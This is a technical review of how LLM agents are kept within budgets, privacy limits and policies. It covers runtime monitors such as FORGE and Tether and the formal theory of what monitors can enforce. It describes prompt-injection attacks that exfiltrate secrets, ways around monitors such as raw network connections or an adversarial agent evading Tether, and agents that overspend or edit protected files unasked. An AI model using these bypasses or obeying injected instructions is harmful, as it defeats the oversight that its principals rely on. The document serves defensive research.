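For a language model agent, the state includes all the text it has read, so the harness can add the remaining budget to the state by writing it into the text. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* tested how well this works without training or enforcement. The researchers used 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a benchmark in which agents answer requests by calling data services. They gave each task a budget of 50 credits and 20 related tools, and set each tool's price at random between 5 and 50 credits per call. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-5 nano, two small OpenAI models. Only GPT-5 nano reasons at length before acting.

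One baseline had no information about costs. Another received the price of each tool and, after every call, the total spent and the amount left. Three other baselines blocked any call that cost more than the remaining budget. DFSDT searches alternative sequences of calls and drops those that go over budget, BTP plans in advance how often the agent may use each tool, and BATS adjusts the agent's behaviour to the budget left. Another language model judged the answers. In the table, a task counts as solved only if the agent stayed within budget.

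| Method | Within budget, GPT-4.1 mini | Solved | Within budget, GPT-5 nano | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost information | 34.5% | 19.1% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| Prices and spending shown | 67.2% | 30.9% | 87.6% | 48.5% |
| DFSDT | 100% | 44.9% | 100% | 57.2% |
| BTP | 100% | 46.4% | 100% | 57.7% |
| BATS | 100% | 53.0% | 100% | 52.8% |
| INTENT | 100% | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% |

Agents that saw prices and their spending still went over budget in 32.8% of tasks with GPT-4.1 mini and 12.4% with GPT-5 nano. In one run, an agent had to collect four kinds of financial data about Google. It spent 38 credits on the first, wrote that it would use the remaining 12 on the next, and then called a tool that cost 23.

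INTENT, the paper's method, is a planner that checks each call before the harness carries it out. It simulates the rest of the run, with a small language model generating tool results as if every call succeeded, and then estimates the plan's cost, allowing for retries. If a call has a predicted chance ρ of returning what the agent needs, the agent will need about 1/ρ attempts, so the expected cost is the price divided by ρ. INTENT approves the call if neither its price nor a set fraction of the plan's estimated cost, here half, exceeds the remaining budget. Otherwise it blocks the call and shows the agent the predicted costs so that the agent can revise its plan.

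In the Google task, the 38-credit call had a predicted success rate of 0.35, which gave an expected cost of about 109 credits. A second call brought the expected total to about 121. Half of that is more than 50, so INTENT blocked the first call. It also blocked a 7-credit alternative with a predicted success rate of 0.02. The agent then found a 9-credit tool, and INTENT approved it along with calls costing 11 and 23 credits, for a total of 43.

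The simple price check is enough to keep every run within budget. Looking ahead helps the agent finish more tasks. With GPT-4.1 mini, the full planner solved 63.8% of tasks, while a version that skipped the simulation and checked only the current call, allowing for retries, still solved 60.2%. An exhaustive search found an affordable solution for only about 82% of the tasks, so some of the others may have been impossible to solve within budget. Compared with the agent without cost information, INTENT used 1.7 times as many tokens with GPT-4.1 mini and 2.4 times as many with GPT-5 nano. The prices were artificial, and stronger models may keep to a stated budget more often.

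### Agents trained to keep a budget

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) combined both parts of state augmentation. The harness stated the total budget at the start of a run and the remaining budget after every turn, and training penalised exceeding the budget. The researchers trained two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mainly on AppWorld, a benchmark where an agent writes Python code to operate simulated apps. They trained a separate agent for each kind of budget (steps, calls to the apps or generated tokens), with six budget sizes each. They repeated the experiment with limits on turns in BabyAI, a simple grid world.

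Before this training, the models often exceeded their budgets. The 9-billion-parameter model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs. It solved 37% of AppWorld tasks within a 36-step budget, and the smaller model solved 19%. Training on task success alone improved task performance but left budget compliance weak.

The researchers compared this baseline with ten rewards that took the budget into account. The table shows how four of them scored a run. The last column gives the average gap, in percentage points, between a reward's within-budget success rate and the best rate any reward achieved at the same budget.

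| Reward | Solved within budget | Failed within budget | Solved over budget | Failed over budget | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | 1 | 0 | Run stops at the budget | Run stops at the budget | 7.56 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Dual | 1 | 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Between −1 and 0 | 2.92 |

Gate is the zero-reward rule from *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, under which a failing agent loses nothing by overspending. Gate-Neg removes that loophole and generally gave the highest rate of runs within budget, but it solved fewer tasks than Gate, possibly because the agent became hesitant near the limit. Dual uses one penalty for the size of the overspend and another that rises when more than 5% of runs at that budget size go over. Each budget size has its own Lagrange multiplier, so the agent cannot make up for overspending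 on small budgets by underspending on large ones. Trunc, in which the harness cuts runs short, did worse than Gate, which suggests that agents learn more from runs that overspend and score badly than from truncated runs.

Agents trained with Gate, Dual or a similar reward adapted to the budget. They made about 1.9 app calls per step when they had only 10 steps, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. Agents trained on task success alone made about one call per step whatever the budget.

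This behaviour carried over to new budgets and tasks. The 9-billion-parameter agent was trained on budgets of 10 to 29 steps and tested on budgets of 4 to 36, and the stronger rewards still gave better compliance and more success within budget than either baseline. The same was generally true on 417 harder AppWorld tasks, some with unfamiliar apps, and on ASTRA, a personal-assistant benchmark with 3,116 scenarios, without further training. The ASTRA test used only step budgets and kept AppWorld's Python interface and budget instructions, so the environment was partly familiar to the agent.

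No reward kept the agents within budget every time, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs a cutoff. Most comparisons use a single training run per reward. The instructions also advised the agents on how to save steps, calls or tokens, and the experiments do not separate the effect of this advice from that of training.

### The agent's resources and its principal's limits

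Lamb and colleagues limited resources that an agent uses up as it works. R1 and R2 instead limit the agent's effects on the outside world, and are set by its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Both kinds of limit can be described by the same subtraction from a budget, but they differ in what happens when the budget runs out. An agent with no steps left can do nothing more, whereas one that has spent its $5,000 still has its other tools and might look for another way to pay, such as a second payment service that the checker does not count. Who keeps the count therefore matters more for R1 than for a step budget.

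The two kinds of limit may also need different rewards. Lamb and colleagues capped the penalty in Dual so that a task solved over budget never scores below a task failed within budget. This order makes sense for tokens, since a useful answer may be worth a little extra computing. It is wrong for R1, where an unfinished purchase at $3,700 is better than a finished one at $5,400. Gate-Neg has the order that R1 needs, but it was also the reward that lowered success within budget somewhat.

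The tool-price experiment is the closer match to R1 because it used a monetary budget that a user might set. It shows that telling small models their spending cap and the amount left does not reliably keep them under the cap. But the agents were buying information for their own work, and they typically overspent by retrying calls or exploring too much. The experiment did not test whether an agent would exceed a cap on payments to others when that was the only way to finish the job. Lamb and colleagues did not test this either, and they leave monetary budgets to future work. They also trained a separate agent for each resource, so their results do not show whether an agent that has learned to save steps would also stay within a token budget or a spending cap.

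## Limits on how much data an agent discloses

A running total is enough for R1, because every dollar uses up the same amount of the budget. Disclosed data does not add up this way. If the purchasing agent emails a customer's address to supplier A twice, a simple count includes both emails, although A learns nothing from the second. If the agent sends A a list of addresses and birth dates without names, and later a list of names and birth dates, A can match the two lists by birth date and work out where many of these people live. Neither list showed this on its own, so a simple count would understate what the agent disclosed.

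*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of leaks between language model agents, counts a protected value only the first time it leaks. One set of 970 runs of up to 20 turns had 311 first-time leaks, with 188 between the first and third turns and only 69 in the last ten. A cap on new disclosures would therefore have had to act early in most of the runs that leaked.

### What to count

A rule about disclosure has to name a unit, and each of the common ones has a weakness.

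| Unit | What a checker counts | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Each email or request sent outside | One message can hold a single record or the whole database |
| Record copies | Every record in every message | Resending a record uses up the cap again |
| Distinct records | Each record once, whoever receives it | A second recipient adds nothing to the count |
| Record-recipient pairs | Each record once per recipient | New fields of a record already sent add nothing |
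| Sensitivity label | The highest level of any data involved | The label is the same for one record and for a million |
| Privacy loss | How far randomised answers can change a recipient's beliefs | Most messages contain no measured randomness |

Whether a run broke the rule can depend on the choice. Suppose the cap is 50 and the agent has to send customer records to suppliers because they ship directly to customers.

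| Event | Record copies | Record-recipient pairs | Distinct records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sends records 1–30 to supplier A | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2. Sends the same 30 to A again in a new format | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 3. Sends records 21–50 to supplier B | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| Verdict | Broken at event 2 | Broken at event 3 | Kept |

R2 counts distinct customer records, so the last column applies and the run keeps the rule. But customers 21 to 30 now have their details at two companies, and a breach at either would expose them. A company worried about that would count pairs of customer and supplier. It could also cap each supplier at 50 records. This run would pass, but so would one that sent 50 records to each of a hundred suppliers.

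None of the three counts distinguishes new fields from repeated ones. If event 1 had contained only addresses and event 2 had added bank details for the same customers, the second and third columns would still show 30 after event 2. The first would show 60, the same as if event 2 had harmlessly resent the addresses. A checker could count each field of each record separately, but that would still not account for what a recipient can infer by combining fields.

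*PlanTwin* (2026) gives each data object its own disclosure budget instead of one cap for everything. The researchers ran 58 tasks in a row without resetting the budgets. By the end, the agent had used up the budgets in all ten subject areas, and the system had blocked eight objects entirely. The agent's plan quality score barely changed, from 0.773 to 0.767. These budgets limit how much an outsider learns about any one object, but not how many objects the outsider learns about.

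A sensitivity label is a level such as public, internal or secret, and data that combines several sources takes the highest level among them. Labels suit rules about where data may go, but they suit R2 badly because they don't record the amount of data. Fifty internal records and fifty thousand both get the label "internal".

### Privacy loss and how it adds up

Differential privacy is the only unit in the table with a mathematical theory of accumulation. It applies to procedures that add random noise to their answers. A procedure M has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for any two versions x and x′ of the data that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers:

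Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

Suppose a supplier asks how many customers bought a recalled part, and the agent replies with a noisy count with ε = 0.1. Changing one customer's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. If the supplier thought there was a 50% chance that a particular customer had bought the part, it can be at most 52.5% sure either way after reading the reply.

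Under the basic composition rule, privacy losses add. If the agent answers ten such questions with fresh noise each time, the total loss is at most 10 × 0.1 = 1.0. The ten factors multiply to e^1.0, about 2.72, so the supplier could now be up to 73% sure. A company could set a privacy budget of 1.0 for the run, and a checker could enforce it in the same way as R1, by refusing the eleventh question. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language model agents, says the accounting must cover the whole session and not each query, and lists this as an open problem.

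The rule gives an upper limit on the loss, and the actual loss depends on how the agent produces its answers. In *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker, a service that repeatedly asks for the same medical values and combines the replies to estimate the true ones. When the agent drew fresh noise for each reply, the attacker's average error fell from 21.8% after one query to 6.2% after 16. Their system, RootGuard, adds noise to each private value once and reuses the stored result in every reply. The attacker then learns no more from 16 replies than from one, so the privacy loss does not grow.

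RootGuard also calculates derived values, such as body mass index, from the stored noisy measurements, which reveals nothing further. Body mass index is weight divided by height squared, so anyone who knows that a patient is 1.8 metres tall with an index of 25 can work out that the patient weighs 81 kg. If the agent instead calculates the index from the true height and weight and then adds new noise, it reveals more about both to the service. Anshumaan and colleagues show that for common medical formulas, this can weaken protection by a factor of more than 100. In tests on eight medical calculations with the same total budget, RootGuard's final results were off by 7.8% on average, compared with 20.3% when noise was added separately to every release.

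An agent's ordinary messages rarely meet the assumptions behind these sums. Someone has to identify the private values, set a range for each and add noise from a known distribution. RootGuard assumes that an earlier step has found every sensitive value without error, and it encrypts names and identifiers because adding noise to a name makes no sense. The purchasing agent might write, "The customer at 12 Mill Lane never received her order." No useful value of ε describes that message, because the agent would almost never have written it if the record had contained a different address. Language models do choose their words partly at random, but nobody has measured how much changing one record would shift the probability of every message a model might write, so a checker has no number to add to the budget.

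### Rules that one trace cannot settle

Some rules limit what a piece of data may influence, such as "nothing the agent tells suppliers may depend on our maximum price". Suppose the maximum is $2,000 and the agent emails a supplier an offer of $1,800. The email contains an ordinary offer and doesn't mention the maximum. In another run, the maximum is $1,500 and the agent offers $1,350. Each offer is 90% of the maximum, a pattern that neither run shows on its own. A supplier who notices it can work out the maximum from any future offer.

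*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives this difference a formal basis. It defines a trace property as a set of traces, which a system satisfies if every trace it can produce is in the set. The paper's example is a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading a file. R2 is also a trace property, since anyone with the full log of a run can count the records sent. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, in effect a list of the systems a policy allows. Checking a hyperproperty may require comparing several of the system's possible runs.

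The main example of a hyperproperty is noninterference, introduced by Goguen and Meseguer in 1982. It requires that removing all actions by users with high clearance would not change what users with low clearance see. Whether one trace is acceptable therefore depends on whether another trace, with the secret actions removed, is also possible. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) classifies requirements about information flow and knowledge in general as hyperproperties.

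A limit on an average across runs is also a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider contrast a limit on the mean response time within each run, which is a trace property, with a limit on the mean over all runs, which is not. The average cost limit in a CMDP is a hyperproperty because it applies to the mean over all runs.

*Hypercontracts* (2021) explains that an examiner needs at least two traces to show that a system breaks noninterference. The traces must start from the same public information and end with different public results. Comparing two traces works well for deterministic software, but a language model can produce different emails from identical inputs. One pair of runs with different offers is therefore weak evidence that the maximum price affected the offer. The examiner would have to run the agent many times with each of two maximum prices and compare the offers.

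Standard temporal logics describe one run at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) extends them to rules that compare runs by adding phrases such as "for every pair of runs". However, its method for checking these formulas needs a formal model of the system, and a language model is far too large for that.

The definition of differential privacy also compares possible outputs, in this case on two versions of the data. A checker can still enforce a privacy budget by reading one trace, because the designers of the noise have already proved a bound, ε, on how much each answer can reveal. The checker only has to add up these bounds.

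### Following data through copies and summaries

Without such a proof, a monitor can treat any output that might depend on a secret as if it contained the secret. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which does this with a graph. Each event in a run is a node, with an arrow to every later event that may have used it. When the model writes a message, FORGE draws arrows to that message from everything in the conversation the model received.

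FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from recorded ones. One rule marks an event as secret if it returned sensitive data, and another marks any event that depends on a secret event. Because the second rule also applies to its own results, the mark follows data through any number of copies, summaries and handovers between agents. A similar pair of rules marks anything influenced by untrusted text. FORGE blocks an email to an outside address if the email has both marks, because an attacker may have planted instructions to steal the secret in the untrusted text.

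In a small test, GPT-4.1 mini had to summarise a document containing hidden instructions to send out secret merger plans. With only a written warning against leaking data, the model sent the plans in all five attempts. FORGE stopped the leak in all five attempts under each of three rule settings, and the agent still completed a harmless email task every time.

A larger test shows the downside of blocking. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the results of an agent's tools. Palumbo and colleagues used it to run 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, five times each, with an agent built on GPT-4o. In every configuration below, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

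| Added protection | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model picks the allowed tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE with labels on the whole conversation | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE with rules on each action's inputs | 0.9% | 62.5% |

With labels on the whole conversation, FORGE refuses any consequential action once the agent has read something untrusted, so it blocks many legitimate actions. The other set of rules checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. These rules nearly doubled the number of completed tasks with about the same security, but the agent still completed fewer than with no added protection. The table includes as successes some attacks whose tool calls FORGE blocked. Without those, the success rates are 0.3% and 0.2%. The remaining attacks worked through the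 agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in this test.

Blocking did not lower success rates in customer service, where the rules mostly concerned procedure and eligibility. On τ²-bench, with three stronger models, FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. After a refusal, FORGE returns an explanation of what was wrong so that the agent can try again.

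A graph shows that a summary depends on a secret, but not how much of the secret remains in it. In another case study, a manager's agent asks the personal agent of an employee named Alex when he is free. The first reply mentions medical appointments and dinner with his parents. FORGE uses a language model to check whether the reply reveals why Alex is busy, then blocks it and has the agent rewrite it without access to the original data. The second reply says only that Alex is unavailable from Tuesday through Wednesday and on Thursday evening. This reply still depends on the appointments, so it would violate strict noninterference, but it reasonably answers the manager's question. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's check can miss a cleverly worded leak.

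FORGE can also add up quantities. For example, one rule stops a coding agent from making further edits once more than 1,000 lines of its changes have gone without a security scan. R2 could work the same way, counting distinct records instead of lines, if software could recognise which records each message contains.

FORGE's guarantee covers only actions that pass through the points it monitors, such as a framework's tool calls and common web request libraries. A script that opens a raw network connection bypasses these points.

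### Labels that move from file to file

An agent with a terminal can do almost anything in a single command, and the command's text may not show what it does. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and records its requests to the operating system. It translates these requests into a short list of actions, such as read, copy and upload, and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows all of them, Tether makes the command's changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them.

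Each file has a label, and so does the agent's context, meaning the text the model has read so far. Actions change the labels:

| Action | Effect on labels |
|---|---|
| The agent reads a file | The context's label rises to the file's level if that is higher |
| The agent writes to a file | The file's label rises to the context's level if that is higher |
| A command copies a file | The copy gets at least the original's label, and the context's label stays the same |
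| A command uploads a file | No change, but the policy checks the labels beforehand |

In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, because the report now has the inventory's label. It also refuses if the data passes through several temporary files first. If the agent reads the inventory and writes a one-line summary, the summary gets the sensitive label too, even if it reveals nothing sensitive. A practical system therefore needs a way to lower a label, for example after a person has approved the text. Tether has no such action yet, but according to the paper it would be easy to add.

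Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that sensitive data can reach only local addresses and approved services, however long the run. The proof covers Tether's list of actions but not the translation from operating system requests to that list, which the researchers tested instead. When they had another agent try to get around an early version, 40% of its attempts succeeded, partly because Tether missed certain links between files. After three rounds of testing and repair, no attempts succeeded.

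The main evaluation replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. In 50 of the 74, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to. In 17, a command such as a search through every folder had opened secret files, and Tether could not detect whether the agent had used their contents. In the other seven, the agent contacted websites not listed in the task. The researchers also tested Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent in which a language model reviews each command. Given the same policy in writing, it stopped 89.2% of the attacks and blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs.

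These figures cover only runs in which Tether could model every action. The researchers also refined the policy on benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too much, so it may do worse on new tasks. Tether cannot yet follow data through databases or background processes, although it can be set to block both. Some attacks, such as adding a hidden flaw to a file that the agent is allowed to edit, do not show up in the flow of data. The researchers estimate that a language model would need to read the content of 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other. Sistla and colleagues also note that Tether enforces only safety properties, which are rules whose violations can always be seen in a finite part of a trace, so it cannot precisely guarantee noninterference.

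Tether in its current form also could not enforce R2. It labels whole files, so it cannot distinguish a spreadsheet with three customers from one with three thousand. The paper leaves counting to future work.

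## Safety, liveness and what a monitor can enforce

Tether can enforce only safety properties, like any system whose only power over an agent is to stop it. Leslie Lamport introduced the term in 1977, in work on proving that concurrent programs behave correctly. He distinguished safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens.

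### Definitions in terms of prefixes

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction precise. They treat a rule as a set P of traces, namely the traces that keep the rule. Every trace is infinite, and a run that ends becomes infinite by repeating its final state forever. Call a prefix p "beyond repair" if no continuation c makes the whole trace pc keep the rule. Then:

- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite prefix that is beyond repair.
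- P is a liveness property if no finite prefix is ever beyond repair.

"Never email the payroll file" is a safety property, because nothing the agent does after sending the file can undo the violation. "Answer every customer message eventually" is a liveness property, because however many messages have piled up, the agent could still answer them all. Alpern and Schneider point out that the bad thing a safety property forbids always happens at an identifiable moment, but the good thing a liveness property requires may not. For example, if an agent must keep returning to its inbox forever, no single visit fulfills the requirement.

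Many rules are neither safety nor liveness properties. One example is "verify supplier B's bank details, and pay B nothing until then". A run that pays B before verification breaks this rule, and no later action can fix the violation. A run that neither verifies nor pays B also breaks it, but no finite prefix shows the violation. The rule therefore splits into a safety property, "no payment to B before verification", and a liveness property, "the agent eventually verifies B".

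Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule of this kind splits in the same way. Their proof uses topology, but the idea fits in a few lines. For any rule P, define two sets of traces:

- S contains every trace with no prefix beyond repair.
- L contains every trace in P, plus every trace that does have a prefix beyond repair.

S is a safety property by construction. L is a liveness property because every finite prefix can be extended to a trace in L. If the prefix is repairable, some continuation is in P and therefore in L, and if it is beyond repair, every continuation is in L. A trace in both S and L has no prefix beyond repair, so it can be in L only if it is in P. Every trace in P is in both sets, so P is exactly the overlap of S and L.

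For supplier B, this construction gives the same safety property but a slightly weaker liveness property, "the agent eventually verifies or pays B". Combining the two properties gives the same result, since the safety property already requires verification before payment.

### Where the four rules belong

| Rule | Kind | Shortest prefix beyond repair |
|---|---|---|
| R1, total spending | Safety | Ends with the payment that takes the total past $5,000 |
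| R2, customer records | Safety | Ends with the message that sends the 51st distinct record |
| R3, verify before paying | Safety | Ends with a payment to an unverified supplier |
| R4, on an endless run | Liveness | None, because the agent can still confirm or cancel |
| R4, on a run that ends | Broken at the last step | Ends with the end of the run, if an order is open |

The entry for R1 assumes that the cap applies at every moment. If only net spending at the end counted, a later refund could bring the total back under the cap, and R1 would no longer be a safety property.

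R4 needs two rows because real runs end. If a purchasing agent worked forever, R4 would mean that every order is eventually confirmed or cancelled, and no finite record could show a violation. But an order still open when a run ends was never confirmed or cancelled during that run.

Two rules can become impossible to satisfy together while each can still be satisfied on its own. In the earlier dead end, the agent paid supplier B and could then afford neither the rest of supplier A's order nor the fee for cancelling it. It had kept R1 so far, and it could still have satisfied R4 if R1 were ignored, but after the payment no continuation satisfied both. Neither rule forbids that payment, so only a checker that looks ahead would stop it.

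### Making R4 a condition on finishing

A monitor is a program that reads a trace event by event and reports whether a rule holds, is broken or is still undecided. A gate is a monitor that can also refuse an action before the harness carries it out. A gate can apply R4 if the harness treats "finish" as a tool call and the company restates the rule as "no finish while an order is open". The restated rule is a safety property because no later event can repair a violation.

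In the purchasing run, if the agent tries to finish after event 5, the gate blocks the attempt and returns the open order to the model as the reason. Once the agent confirms or cancels the order, the gate lets the agent finish.

The restated rule is weaker than R4, because an agent that never calls "finish" cannot break it. Suppose the supplier's cancellation service is down, and the agent keeps trying until it reaches the harness's step limit. The harness then ends the run with the order open, and the gate has no call to refuse because the agent never called "finish". A timeout or an exhausted token budget has the same effect.

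The harness controls some of these endings and can prepare for them. It can stop the model shortly before the time limit and cancel the open orders itself, as long as it has kept back enough time and money to do so. A crash of the harness is harder to handle, because the program that would cancel the orders has failed. The list of open orders then has to be stored outside the harness, where a separate program can read it and cancel them. The company could also arrange for suppliers to drop any order that nobody confirms within an hour, so that nobody has to cancel orders after a crash.

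Adding a deadline to R4, such as "confirm or cancel every order within an hour", makes it a safety property even without a "finish" event, because a monitor can detect a violation when the hour is up. But a gate cannot enforce the deadline by refusing actions, because that doesn't stop the hour from passing.

### What halting can and cannot enforce

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a system can enforce if it watches a program's steps and terminates the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor knows what has happened so far. It does not know what the program will do next, or what it would have done in other runs. Schneider derived three consequences:

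1. The monitor judges each run on its own, so it cannot enforce rules that compare runs, such as noninterference.
2. The run might stop at any moment, so the monitor must reject any prefix that would break the rule if the run ended there, even if a later step would have repaired it.
3. The monitor can reject a run only after finitely many steps.

A rule that satisfies all three conditions is a safety property. So a monitor that can only halt a run enforces only safety properties.

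R4 in its original wording shows why the second condition matters. After event 2, the purchasing agent has one open order, and a run that ended there would break R4. The monitor would therefore have to stop the agent from placing any order. "Place no orders" is a safety property that guarantees R4, but it makes the agent useless. Schneider notes that a monitor can always enforce a stricter rule than the intended one, but the stricter rule forbids some acceptable runs.

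Schneider describes these monitors as security automata, which keep some state and update it after each step. For R1, the state is a single number and the automaton has two transitions:

pay(x), if total + x ≤ 5,000 → total := total + x
any other event → no change

If no transition applies, the monitor halts the run. The short lists of values that a checker can keep for R1, R2 and R3 are security automata in this sense. Several can run side by side and together enforce all their rules. Basin (2012) gives history-based access control as an example of what execution monitoring can enforce.

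The converse of Schneider's result fails, because a monitor cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a limit on how many seconds a user may wait for a resource. A violation is visible in a finite prefix, but terminating the program doesn't prevent it, because time keeps passing. If the limit is a number of execution steps, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program, because no further steps occur. This kind of enforcement can still leave an agent's obligations unmet. If a rule gives the agent ten events to confirm an order and the monitor halts the run after nine, the agent has not broken the deadline, but the order is still unconfirmed.

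The monitor must also receive every relevant event, and the program must not be able to alter the monitor. Schneider's automaton for "send no messages after reading a file" works only if its definition of sending covers every way a message can leave the system.

### What a halt leaves behind

Halting the purchasing run at event 6 keeps it within the spending cap (R1) but breaks R4, because the agent never reaches event 7, where it would have confirmed supplier A's order.

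A halt can do damage even when the run has kept all four rules. Suppose supplier C wants payment in advance. The agent verifies C's bank details, pays $900, and then tries to send the order, which includes delivery addresses for 60 customers. That would break R2, so the monitor halts the run, and the company has paid $900 without placing an order. All four rules still hold because spending is under the cap, no customer records have gone out, the agent verified C before paying, and no order is open.

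Schneider has a similar example from electronic commerce. A security automaton can require that, once a customer has paid, the seller does nothing except deliver the service. But the seller can satisfy this rule by stopping and keeping the money. A halting monitor cannot enforce a rule that payment guarantees service, because that rule is not a safety property. Current work on agents has the same problem. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, systems that block unsafe actions do not automatically ensure that the agent completes its task safely.

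For language model agents, refusing only the forbidden action and letting the run continue is usually better. The agent could then split the order to C or ask a person for help. Schneider also considered this option and found that a monitor that may either halt a program or notify it of the refused step enforces the same class of rules as one that only halts. Refusing gives the agent a chance to finish properly but does not guarantee that it will.

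### Monitors that change the run

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) asked what else a monitor can enforce if it can do more than halt the program. They model a monitor as a machine that receives the actions the program attempts and outputs the actions that actually happen.

| Monitor | Powers | In the purchasing run |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Halt the run | Stops everything at event 6 |
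| Suppression automaton | Halt, or drop single actions | Drops the payment at event 6 and lets event 7 through |
| Insertion automaton | Halt, or add actions | Cancels open orders when the agent calls "finish" |
| Edit automaton | Drop and add actions | Holds back a payment until the agent has placed the order |

A monitor must be sound, meaning that its output always keeps the rule, and transparent, meaning that it does not change the effect of runs that already keep the rule. Which properties it can enforce depends on how strictly we interpret transparency. If every action of an acceptable run must go through before the next one arrives, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions, then all four kinds of monitor enforce exactly the safety properties. They can't enforce more because a monitor has to change a bad prefix to fix it, and if the prefix was repairable, the program might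 have gone on to repair it itself, in which case the monitor has altered an acceptable run.

This limit loosens if some sequences cannot occur. If every run is certain to end with a "finish" call that the monitor receives, an insertion automaton can enforce R4 by adding any missing cancellations just before that call. In a related case from Ligatti and colleagues, a developer has modified every program to close its open files on exit. Even a truncation automaton can then enforce a rule that files must be closed at the end, because it can safely let a program open a file.

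A monitor can also enforce more rules if its output only has to be equivalent to the original run. An edit automaton can then enforce any rule on finite runs, as long as a program can decide whether a given run keeps it. The automaton holds back every action until the sequence so far is acceptable, then releases the whole batch. For example, a customer at a market may take apples and pay for them in either order. The automaton releases the two actions only as a pair, so nobody takes apples without paying. With supplier C, the automaton would hold back the $900 until the agent had placed the order.

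This rarely works for agents, because they need the result of one tool call to choose the next. To confirm an order, the purchasing agent needs the order number that the supplier sends back, and the harness cannot invent one. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) gives the example that a monitor cannot pretend to have sent an email, wait for the reply, and then decide not to send it. Holding back works for a payment that the harness can queue and whose result the agent doesn't need until later. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on tool-using agents, points to mandatory-results automata, a later model that includes the results of actions as well as the actions.

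The 2005 paper also covers runs that never end. An edit automaton can enforce any rule for which an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are acceptable, again provided that a program can check each prefix. R4 does not have this form. Suppose an agent that runs continuously places order 1, places order 2, confirms 1, places order 3, confirms 2, and so on. It eventually confirms every order, but from the first order onwards at least one is always open. A monitor that waits until no order is open would never release any orders.

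### Can checks on single actions judge a whole run?

In *From Admission to Invariants*, Fernandez (2026) claims a more basic limit. When a company authorises an agent, it has some idea of how the agent should behave, which Fernandez represents as a set A₀ of acceptable runs. The enforcement system gives each run a signal g, which is 1 if the system detects a violation and 0 otherwise. According to the paper's central theorem, no one can determine from g whether a run is in A₀, however sophisticated the enforcement rules are.

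The proof uses two runs with g = 0, one inside A₀ and one outside. If A₀ is the set of runs that satisfy R1 and the only check is the $2,000 limit per payment, the seven-event purchasing run and the same run without event 6 are such a pair. Both pass the check, but only the shorter one stays within the cap.

The theorem assumes what Fernandez calls local observability, which means that the signal may depend only on tests of individual actions, such as whether the agent used a forbidden tool or delegated a task through too many levels. Under that assumption, the conclusion holds for rules like R1. Kurady and colleagues make the same point about step checks. The theorem requires only that A₀ contain some runs and exclude others, but the conclusion does not hold for every such A₀. If A₀ is "never use the delete tool", for example, a check on single actions identifies it exactly. The proof takes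 for granted that the unacceptable run breaks a rule about the whole run.

A monitor with memory does not satisfy local observability, so the theorem does not apply to it. For example, if g becomes 1 as soon as the running total passes $5,000, then g = 0 for exactly the runs that keep R1. Fernandez writes that every practical enforcement mechanism known to the author satisfies local observability, but Schneider's automata already carried state from step to step in 2000. The labels in Sistla and colleagues' system and the spending budgets in Amazon's payment sessions also carry state. Local observability is more accurate as a description of common practice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that the runtime monitors it surveys provide guarantees for only one step or a short stretch of a run.

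Fernandez accepts that the theorem would not apply to a signal that can consult A₀ at each step, and presents the paper's remedy as a way to provide such a signal. The remedy records which tools the agent uses in its first 50 steps, then scores how far its later behaviour departs from that record. It also accounts for how risky the tools are and how deeply the agent delegates. Because the score depends on the run's history, the remedy is itself a monitor with memory.

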